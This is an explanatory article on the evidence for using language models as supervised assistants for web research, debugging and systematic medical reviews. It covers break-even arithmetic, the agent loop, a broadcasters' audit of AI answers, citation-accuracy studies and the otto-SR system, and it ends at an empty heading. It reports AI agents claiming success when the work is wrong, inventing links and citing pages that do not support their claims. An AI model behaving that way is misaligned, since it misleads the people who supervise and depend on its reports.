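# Language models as supervised junior assistants for web research, debugging and routine engineering: the evidence of usefulness

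## The junior-assistant role and how its usefulness is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text or code in response to a request. Many people now use LLMs like junior assistants, to search the web, read papers, track down software bugs and do repetitive engineering work. In this supervised use, a person sets each task, checks the result and takes responsibility for it. It suits bounded tasks, where the person can state beforehand what a finished result looks like. How much time it saves depends on how often the model gets the task right and how long the person takes to check.

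### Where the comparison comes from

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, was an early source of the comparison between language models and junior assistants. In *On-boarding your AI Intern* (2023), he described chatbots as free interns that work extremely fast and often make things up, and he sorted a person's work by how much of it to hand over. "Delegated" tasks are time-consuming and of low importance, and the person reviews the results. "Automated" tasks go to the model without review. Mollick expected that category to stay very small for now, though he admitted to running Python programs written by a chatbot without knowing any Python.

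The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes from my appearance on the Software Misadventures Podcast*, compared language models to an intern who has memorized the documentation for every programming language and is "massively overconfident". He said he gets good code from models because he knows what to ask for and spots mistakes quickly, but he would not rely on one for legal advice because he is not a lawyer. He can still miss a model's mistakes in his own field. He once reported a bug to GitHub and then found that the fault was in test code a model had written for him, in two technologies he uses constantly.

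The engineer Liz Fong-Jones (2025) compares a language model to a junior developer who has read every textbook but lacks context, with no experience of the particular codebase and no memory of anything except the last hour of instructions. Justin Skycak, in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*, adds that such a junior helps with brainstorming and with fully specified work. Between those stages, someone has to work out what to build, and a junior left to do that alone may deliver something that runs but does not solve the problem.

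Matt Kretz's *Your AI coding assistant is not a junior developer* (2026) criticizes the comparison, pointing out that a human junior learns from each task, while a model improves through retraining. A junior's mistakes also tend to follow from inexperience, so a supervisor can trace them. A model's mistakes include fluent fabrications that are hard to predict from the context, which makes it difficult to decide which parts of a draft to check.

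Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, said in Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that AI agents did not yet work by the standard of an intern one might hire, partly because a person could not tell them something once and have them remember it. Assignments have grown since then. Mollick said at UNLEASH's human-resources conference in April 2026 that a person can assign an AI seven or eight hours of work (UNLEASH, 2026). OpenAI has also used the word "intern" for one of its research goals.

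The case for usefulness rests on the claims that models read quickly, connect information across sources, and handle routine engineering under supervision. Fast reading helps only if the model accurately reports what it read. Connecting sources lets a person learn of a relevant paper or a known solution without having to search for it by name. *Treat Your LLM Like a Junior Dev, Not an Oracle*, a programmer's blog post, gives a small example of routine work. The programmer needed a function that turns eleven kinds of web content into their standard labels, wrote two of the cases by hand, and had the model fill in the other nine in seconds. Anyone who knows the labels can check nine such lines almost as fast, but the programmer would not trust a model with "any real code".

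### How a model becomes an agent

On its own, a language model only produces text. It cannot open a file or load a web page. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, and Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. Ordinary software around the model, the harness, assembles a prompt. This contains the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as web search or a terminal that runs commands.
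2. The model produces text in response. The text is either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool.
3. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the tool and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and produces text again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user in place of another tool request.

Willison, in *How coding agents work*, shows the exchange with a question about the weather in San Francisco. The model replies with a line of text that names a weather function and the city. The harness picks out that line, runs the function and pastes the result, 61 degrees and partly cloudy, into the prompt so the model can use it to answer.

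Debugging works the same way, with more steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. A deep-research tool is an agent that runs many web searches, reads the pages and writes a report with citations. It has no equivalent of rerunning the tests, because a search returns a page whether or not that page supports the sentence the model then writes.

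How the loop ends and how much the model remembers both matter to a supervisor. The loop stops when the model produces a closing message, which may report success when the work is wrong. Every model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, and a long job can fill it. Codex and Claude Code then replace the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, but users can keep standing instructions in a file that loads every time, and Claude Code also saves its own notes between sessions. Karpathy's complaint is therefore only partly true now, although the model itself still doesn't learn from the job.

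### The break-even rule

Delegation saves time when

**briefing time + checking time + (chance of failure × repair time) < time to do the task oneself.**

Take a task that needs 60 minutes by hand. Briefing the model takes 5 minutes, checking takes 10, and there is a 30% chance that the person must redo everything. The expected cost is 5 + 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes, a saving of 27. Now suppose the check takes 25 minutes and the chance of a full redo is 50%. The cost is 5 + 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 minutes, and the saving is zero. (The rule treats the model's running time as free, since the person can do something else meanwhile.)

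The longer a person spends briefing the model and checking its work, the more often the model must succeed for delegation to save time. If a task takes an hour by hand, the model must succeed more than a quarter of the time when briefing and checking take 15 minutes, and more than half the time when they take 30. Even a model that never failed would make the work only four times as fast with 15 minutes of briefing and checking, and twice as fast with 30. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) proves this limit in general form and notes that accuracy benchmarks do not measure the times that determine it.

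OpenAI has published a version of the rule that uses measured times and win rates. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals write tasks from their own work. Other professionals then compared the model's result with a human expert's, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks in the public set, an expert needed 404 minutes on average and a reviewer 109. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, needed about four and a half minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as the expert if nobody checks its work. Reviewers preferred its work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the rest, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, delegating would take longer than doing the work unaided.

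Assuming a full redo is harsh, because the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing entries was "acceptable but subpar". Lijo therefore treats 1.12 as the bottom of a range. The top is 3.56, which applies if repairs cost nothing.

Better models change the result considerably. Mollick's *Management as AI superpower* applies the same reasoning to GPT-5.2, which tied or beat the experts 72% of the time. Assuming a seven-hour task and an hour of checking, he estimates a saving of three hours. His inputs give about four hours, before subtracting the time spent writing the prompt. Replacing his hour of checking with GDPval's measured review time gives about three.

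Checking won't catch every error, so the left side of the rule must also include the chance that an error slips through, multiplied by the damage it does later. Lijo illustrates the problem with two imaginary analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, so the careless analyst looks better if only time is measured.

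Lijo's remedy is to divide the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task, counting only errors beyond those people make unaided. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. For the 60-minute task above, where the tool saves 27 minutes at the same error rate, the limit is 900 minutes. The limit can be far lower with real figures. Lijo applies the calculation to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with the model and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60.0% reached the right answer, against 84.5% without it. The tool was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

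A worker who skips checking an AI's output may not bear the consequences of a missed error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how often to delegate and how carefully to check, in an institution with its own stakes in success and failure. When the AI is less reliable than the worker, delegating without checking can lower the overall chance of success. Quality can fall even when the worker acts rationally, because the worker's trade-off differs from the institution's.

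Lijo also works out when a supervisor could reasonably stop checking. Suppose a reader takes five minutes on average to find an existing error, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The first minute of checking then has roughly a one-in-five chance of catching an error if one exists, and a catch saves 590 minutes. That minute is worthwhile if at least about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below that threshold, someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors.

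### What each kind of study can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is easy to rerun and can measure a model's success without intervention, the share of tasks the model finishes correctly with no human help. It is harder to establish what the score means outside the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on language-model benchmarks, focuses on this problem and argues that a benchmark is only as useful as its link to the real activity it represents. Benchmark tasks are also often selected from work that is easy to grade and comes with complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A supervisor has to spend briefing time supplying that context, but benchmark prompts usually include it, so the score doesn't account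 for that time.

In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides which people or tasks get the AI tool, so the two groups differ only by luck and by the tool. This gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but it is expensive, and small trials miss modest effects. An early-2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covered 16 developers and 246 tasks and found experienced developers 19% slower with AI. Lijo calculates that a trial of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,350 tasks. Developers did each task only once, with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. The trial can measure the average effect, but the share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

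Randomization protects only the comparison between people who take part. Results can still be distorted when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. This distortion, called a selection effect, has become a serious problem for trials of AI tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that developers declined to join a later trial because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers gain the most from it, the trial understates the benefit. METR cautions that the speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the data.

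Comparisons of firms before and after they adopt a tool cover far more people and ordinary work. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences. If output rises by 30% at adopting firms and by 10% at other firms over the same months, the estimated effect of the tool is 20 percentage points. This estimate is right only if output at the adopting firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate as at the others. But firms choose when to adopt, and one that buys AI tools early may also be hiring or starting new products. The number of pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review before they join a project, can also be a misleading measure of output, because a team can double its count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

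Surveys are the easiest evidence to collect and can cover things that logs don't record, but they measure what people believe. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about their gains from AI. The median estimates were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. The gap is plausible, since people use AI to build things, such as dashboards, that they would not otherwise have thought worth the time. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may well have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have overestimated their gains, since participants in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI on their own speed by 40 percentage points. Seven survey respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that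 both had overstated the gain.

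## Web research: an audit of AI answers and their sources

An assistant that searches the web can get a fact wrong, and it can also cite a page that does not support what it wrote. Bad citations are a particular problem in supervised use, because a supervisor relies on the citations to find the wrong facts. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) measured both faults. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers from AI assistants and found a significant problem in 45% of them. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.)

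### The broadcasters' audit

The broadcasters came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The 271 participating journalists did not know which assistant had written which answer.

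The journalists graded the answers on accuracy (including that of direct quotes), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions in the broadcaster's name. For sourcing, they checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. A problem counted as significant if it made a material difference, for instance if it could mislead the reader. In total, 81% of answers had at least one problem, significant or minor.

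| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Context | Direct quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% | 12% |

The last column covers only the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote. The assistants hardly differed in overall accuracy, and each made significant errors in 18% to 22% of its answers.

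Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made a wrong or uncheckable statement about where its information came from, typically "according to" a broadcaster it did not link to. BBC/EBU suspect that the request to use the broadcaster's reporting prompted these claims, so Gemini might have done better without that request. Excluding Gemini lowers the share of answers with a significant sourcing problem from 31% to 18%, and the share with a significant problem of any kind from 45% to about 34%.

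Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. When asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article and reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

How often answers had problems depended heavily on the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, as did 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A supervisor with little time should therefore first check answers that involve changing totals, developing stories or judgment.

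Nobody gave the audit's 30 questions to a junior researcher, so the results can't show whether a person would have done better in the same time. The journalists who graded the answers also worked for organizations with a stake in the outcome, and Canada's public broadcaster was among several media companies suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Project teams rechecked every significant problem the journalists reported, which guards against unfair marks but would not catch errors the journalists missed.

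The models are also old by now. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Assistants were already improving then. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of the answers the BBC reviewed that had a significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in this one. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress. The samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers.

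In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 figures in reporting the EBU's latest appeal. A narrower test came out the next month. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, put 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and repeated them less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots' results are encouraging on accuracy,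 but a chatbot can reject a false story and still cite the wrong source for its correction.

### How a deep-research tool works and where errors enter

The assistants in the audit gave fairly short answers. Deep-research tools produce longer reports by splitting the work among several runs of a language model, each with its own instructions. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three leading open-source tools: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

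A model first plans the work by breaking the request into an outline. MS-Agent does this before it searches for anything. If the plan leaves out a subject, the tool may never search for it, and checking the finished report's citations won't reveal the gap.

Next, a search engine returns pages and a "searcher" model condenses them, either by summarizing or by copying passages verbatim. Poor sources enter at this stage. In the broadcasters' audit, Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without saying so. Good sources can also drop out. Perplexity's answer to the Portuguese broadcaster RTP was that RTP had no coverage of why people hate Tesla, although it had published articles on the subject.

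A model can also misreport a reliable source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI tools on investment research, describes an AI-generated report that gave February 2024 as the date the UK competition regulator closed its investigation of Amazon. The report cited the regulator's page, but the timetable there gives the closing date as 3 November.

A "researcher" model then turns the condensed material into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" model, which manages the whole job, assembles the final report. MS-Agent has an extra model that drafts the chapters. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone. Each time the text passes from one model to the next, a claim can lose its citation or pick up the wrong one.

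To find out which stage is at fault, the audit compared sampled sentences from each stage with the text that stage had received. A sentence counted as a hallucination if that text did not fully support it. A supported sentence could still fail if it relied on uncited material, had no citation, or cited only some of the sources it needed. The table gives the share of sentences with any of these mistakes. Copied passages failed if they had lost context they needed.

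| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: copied passages | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher: summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher: notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter: chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator: final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize one page at a time, while AI-Q summarizes all the pages that a query returns, and its summaries have a far higher error rate. The systems also use different models, so the number of pages may not fully explain the gap. TrajectoryKit ran entirely on a small open model, which probably explains much of its orchestrator's 92.5%. Still, the pattern suggests that models are much better at reporting what one document says than at combining several and keeping track of which said what. Combining sources is a large part of what people want from a research assistant.

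Some early mistakes never reach the reader because the orchestrator uses only some of the notes. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in final reports. About 31% of these were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, where the claim matched the tool's notes but the reader could not trace it properly to a source.

These figures come from 20 research requests and an automated judge, GPT-5 mini. The judge agreed with graduate students on 76% of the 50 sentences that both graded. The method also assumes each stage's input is correct, so an accurate summary of an unreliable page counts as correct. Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple repairs, telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it passages from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. Citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, rose by 5%.

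### How often citations support their claims

*CompareDR* (2026), a method for comparing deep-research reports, separates whether a citation supports a claim from whether the claim is true. A page that backs only part of a claim gives partial support. A page that fails to load does not count as contradicting the claim. If another page proves the claim, the claim is true, but the original citation is still bad.

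The broadest comparison of models is *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC. They had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. Software extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates.

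For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, and 81% to 96% of citations led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the claim only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini, the lowest scorer, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest. Newer models were not reliably better on this measure. GPT-5.4 scored 48%, against 59% for GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, against 77% for Opus 4.5.

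The scoring is strict in ways that probably lower these numbers. Claims the judge was uncertain about counted as failures. A citation at the end of a passage also had to support all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was intended for only the last one. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by hand on only 50 to 100 of its decisions. They describe a set of 130 queries, but their published success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, can't come from 130 queries per model. The rates are consistent with 30 queries per model, so each score may be based on a smaller sample.

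*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked citations in answers to unsolved biomedical research questions. Three open models, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1, produced 4,649 citations to real papers or trials. The cited work supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. When a second model judged the citations, the unsupported share was 10.6%. As far as the test could detect, unsupported citations were about as likely in well-grounded answers as in poor ones, so the quality of an answer doesn't show whether its citations support its claims.

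Studies of this kind have produced very different figures. *Deep FinResearch Bench* found that readers could not use the citations in financial reports to verify 10% to 20% of the claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two earlier benchmarks. On the first, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On the second, a set of 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system reached 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

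Part of the disagreement is about what counts as support. In *OpenBioRQ*, 37% of citations support the whole claim, and 84% support at least part of it. The stricter figure is usually more relevant to a supervisor, because a page that confirms a merger but not its price doesn't help someone who needs the price.

All these scores cover what a report contains, but a report can have perfect citations and still omit the most important finding. The broadcasters' context criterion comes closest to measuring omissions, because it covers whether an answer gave a non-expert enough information and the relevant perspectives. Copilot, which tended to write the shortest answers, failed it significantly in 23% of cases, more than twice the rate of ChatGPT or Perplexity.

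### Invented references

In the broadcasters' audit, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK plausible links to pages that never existed. Some of the invented links pointed to the broadcasters' own sites, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted stories on polarizing topics.

A claim may be true even if its reference is invented, so a reader who rejects a claim because of a dead link may discard a correct fact. *Deep FinResearch Bench* found a report that correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a page that would not load. The Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page either. This is strong evidence that the reference was invented, but not proof, because the archive doesn't hold every page.

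Estimates of how often models invent references vary widely. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues that put the rate of hallucinated citations at 11% to 57% across commercial models. In Onweller and colleagues' own test, no commercial model had more than 6% of its links fail, including links to paywalled pages and pages that had since moved. Nearly all the citations in *OpenBioRQ* also existed, except those from GLM-5.1, which mostly made up clinical trial registration numbers.

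The figures may be low because these tools copy addresses from their search results instead of generating them. For such tools, the larger problem is now citations to real pages that don't support the claim. These are harder to catch than invented addresses, because software can test thousands of links in minutes, but someone has to read the page to check whether it supports the claim.

### Why finding hard facts is not enough

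AI companies often test web research with benchmarks of hard-to-find facts. One well-known benchmark, BrowseComp, supplied some of the PwC team's queries. Each of its questions has a short answer that takes a lot of searching to find but is easy to check against a key. A high score shows that a model can keep searching until it finds an obscure fact, which is useful for questions of that kind.

The benchmark is weaker evidence about reports because it grades only one final answer. A model can misread five pages along the way and still get full credit if that answer is right. In a report, an error in any claim matters. If a tool gets each claim right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a report with 40 claims will be free of errors only about 13% of the time.

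Long searches may make citations worse. Onweller and colleagues at PwC varied how many times a model could use its tools. When they raised the number from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic throughout. The researchers think the models had too much material to keep track of, which is consistent with AI-Q's trouble summarizing many pages at once. They tested only two models, though, and a longer search may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

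So a supervisor can't assume that a report built on 150 searches is more trustworthy than a short one. The longer report may cover more of the topic, but it also gives the supervisor more to check.

### The time it takes to check

Journalists in the broadcasters' audit said that checking a single answer could take hours. They checked quotes, context and tone as well as citations, and missing or irrelevant links slowed them down. Few ordinary users would need to be so thorough. But by the break-even rule, an answer that takes even an hour to check saves no time on a question that a person could research in an hour.

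The PwC test gives a rough idea of how long it would take to check a longer report. GPT-5 Mini wrote 1,272 claims with citations. If these were spread over 30 reports, each had about 42, and checking them at three minutes apiece would take just over two hours. If they were spread over all 130 queries, each report had about 10, and checking them would take about half an hour. Either could be worthwhile for a report that would take a day to write by hand, provided that the sources support most of the claims. At a support rate of 50%, the person also has to find new sources for half the claims or cut them.

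Many people don't check AI answers against their sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Separate BBC research, cited by BBC/EBU, found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarize information accurately.

Checking a random sample of citations is a reasonable compromise. If only half of a report's citations support their claims, the chance that ten picked at random will all pass is about one in a thousand, so a small sample is usually enough to identify a bad report. It is much less useful for confirming a good one, because if 90% of the citations are sound, all ten will pass about a third of the time, and the supervisor won't know which of the rest are bad. The supervisor therefore still needs to check each claim that a decision depends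 on.

A second model can do the first round of checking at little cost, as the automated judges in these studies do. But Hirsch and colleagues' judge disagreed with people on about a quarter of sentences, and the two judges in *OpenBioRQ* disagreed on how many citations were wrong. Such judges are good enough to decide which claims a person should read first, but a person still has to check the ones that matter. Asking for the exact passage behind each claim also helps, because the reader doesn't have to search a long page, and copied passages were among the most reliable output in Hirsch and colleagues' test.

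These tools save the most time when a person uses them to find pages and then reads those pages. The commercial models in the PwC test nearly always gave a working link, usually to a page on the right topic. Someone who meant to read the sources anyway loses little if the summary is wrong. But reading the sources doesn't make up for pages the tool never found. In medicine, where a review is supposed to include every relevant trial, a missed study can change the conclusion.

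## Reading the literature: automated systematic reviews in medicine

A systematic review answers a question, usually a medical one, by finding every study that has tested it and combining the results. Many clinical guidelines rest on such reviews. Reviewers follow a written procedure, and researchers have measured how often they make mistakes, so a model's reading can be compared with a known human standard. The most ambitious attempt to automate this work is otto-SR, a system built on language models that redid 12 published reviews in 2025. In its developers' tests, it found more of the relevant studies than human reviewers did and made fewer mistakes when copying out data. But people still checked the system's results, and Cochrane, the research network that published the 12 reviews, requires authors who rely on a language model to either check its output or test the tool within their own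 review.

### How a systematic review works

Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, describe the procedure, which has six stages:

1. The team writes a protocol that fixes the question and the rules for which studies count. One rule might be to accept only randomized trials in adults.
2. The team searches medical databases. The terms are broad, to avoid missing anything, so most of the results are irrelevant.
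3. Reviewers screen the results. They read titles and abstracts first, discard whatever clearly breaks the rules, and then read the remaining papers in full.
4. They extract data from each study that qualifies, such as the number of patients and the size of the effect.
5. They assess the risk of bias, meaning the chance that a flaw in a study's design distorted its result. Patients who know which treatment they received may report their symptoms differently, for instance.
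6. They pool the results into a weighted average, a calculation known as a meta-analysis.

A systematic review often takes more than a year, much of it spent on screening, and some of the evidence can be out of date by the time the review appears. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that reviewers also make errors in about 15% of data items, most of them minor, such as rounding mistakes.

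This procedure suits language models better than an open-ended research report does. It breaks the job of combining sources, which the deep-research tools did poorly, into thousands of small questions, each about a single document, such as whether an abstract describes a randomized trial. Ordinary statistical software can pool the results.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe how well a person or a model screens studies: sensitivity, the share of relevant studies kept, and specificity, the share of irrelevant studies discarded.

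Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 200 are relevant, and a model screens them with 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Model keeps | Model discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 194 | 6 | 200 |
| Irrelevant | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 390 | 9,610 | 10,000 |

A person then reads 390 abstracts instead of 10,000. At 30 seconds each, that takes a little over three hours instead of 83.

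The model's specificity is 98%, but half of the abstracts it keeps are irrelevant because irrelevant abstracts outnumber relevant ones 49 to 1. If only 20 of the 10,000 were relevant, the model would keep about 19 of them and 200 irrelevant ones. So a supervisor can't estimate the reading load from specificity alone.

Reading the 196 wrongly kept abstracts takes less than two hours, and the person reading them will throw them out. The 6 missed studies are harder to find because they are among 9,604 abstracts that the model was right to discard. If the supervisor read a random 500 of the discarded abstracts, they would have only about a 27% chance of finding at least one of the six.

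How much a missed study matters depends on its size and its result. Suppose two small trials each estimate that a drug shortens hospital stays by 9 hours, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 4 hours. A larger trial finds no effect, with a standard error of 2 hours. Pooling commonly weights each trial by one divided by the square of its standard error, so the large trial counts four times as much as each small one:

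**(1 × 9 + 1 × 9 + 4 × 0) / 6 = 3 hours**

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 6.2 hours, which includes zero, so the benefit is not statistically significant. If the screener misses the large trial, the estimate rises to 9 hours, with an interval from 3.5 to 14.5, and the drug appears to work. Missing six small trials out of 200 would usually change very little, unless the model tends to miss trials of a particular kind, such as those that found no benefit.

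### What otto-SR did

Christian Cao of the University of Toronto led the development of otto-SR, which uses two OpenAI models from early 2025, GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for data extraction. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the team's paper, describes a four-phase test. The first two phases compared the system directly with graduate-level human researchers.

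| Measure | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction: accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The screening test used 32,357 search results from five reviews. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about 7 of the 200 relevant studies in the earlier example and wrongly keep 206 abstracts. The human researchers would miss 37 and wrongly keep 186. A reviewer using the system would therefore be much better off, with 30 more relevant studies and only 20 more irrelevant abstracts.

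The extraction test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies, or about nine per study. If errors were independent, otto-SR would make at least one error in roughly half of the studies, and the human researchers in about seven out of eight. Some errors distort a review's results far more than others. For example, an extractor might record a trial's standard error as its standard deviation, which describes the spread among patients. In a trial of 100 patients, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so this mistake would make the trial look ten times as precise as it was and give it a hundred times the weight in the pooled result.

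The third phase tested judgments about the risk of bias in 345 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with a reference standard was 0.98 with a checklist for randomized trials and 0.95 with one for observational studies, but only 0.74 with one for studies of diagnostic tests. This phase had no direct comparison with human researchers, so it's unclear whether they would also have found the diagnostic studies harder.

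In the last phase, otto-SR reproduced and updated the main analysis of all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's journal, working from 146,276 search results. Using a whole issue made it harder for the team to choose easy reviews. In about three-quarters of the reviews, the system wrongly excluded no studies. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews.

In two of the 12 reviews, an effect became statistically significant, and in a third, an effect stopped being significant. Two people had verified the screening and extraction results behind these calculations. The changes don't necessarily mean that the original reviews contained mistakes, because an update also includes trials published after the original search. A result can also gain or lose significance when the estimate has barely changed.

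In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a May 2026 conference abstract with the same title as the paper, Cao calls this performance "superhuman" and reports that the system did the 12 reviews in two days, equivalent to about 12 work-years by traditional methods. That comparison favors otto-SR because a traditional review includes writing the protocol, designing the search, analyzing secondary questions and writing up the findings, whereas otto-SR redid one main analysis per review from a question that other people had already defined. By the break-even rule, the time people spent checking its results should also count toward the AI's total.

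### When the human answers are wrong

These scores depend on an answer key made by people, who make mistakes too. In the screening phase, the team graded everyone against the original reviews' final decisions. If the original reviewers had overlooked an eligible trial, a model that correctly kept it would be marked wrong.

In the earlier example, suppose that 20 of the 196 "irrelevant" abstracts the model kept were eligible. The model would then have found 214 of 220 relevant studies and raised 176 false alarms. The reviewers who wrote the answer key would have found only 200 of the 220. A faulty key can therefore make a model look worse than it is, and it hides the reviewers' own mistakes.

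The key may also have been unfair to the human researchers in the comparison. Their 81.7% measures how often they kept studies that other people had included, and reasonable reviewers can disagree about borderline cases when the rules are vague. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2024) suggests using language models to measure how clear and reproducible a review's screening rules are.

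Cao's team dealt with the problem better in the later phases. For data extraction and risk of bias, blinded adjudicators re-examined the original reviews' answers to create a corrected key. For the 12 Cochrane reviews, two people examined every discrepancy. That procedure can show that the system was right and the original authors were wrong, but it can't detect a mistake that both made, such as missing the same trial. To estimate how many such mistakes remain, someone would have to check a random sample of the cases where the system and the original authors agreed.

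The objection casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the comparison between otto-SR and people, because both were graded against the same answer key. It also weakens the case for treating human review as a perfect standard. An assistant that misses 3% of relevant studies is a good replacement for a reviewer who misses 18%, though not for a flawless one.

### Results from other teams

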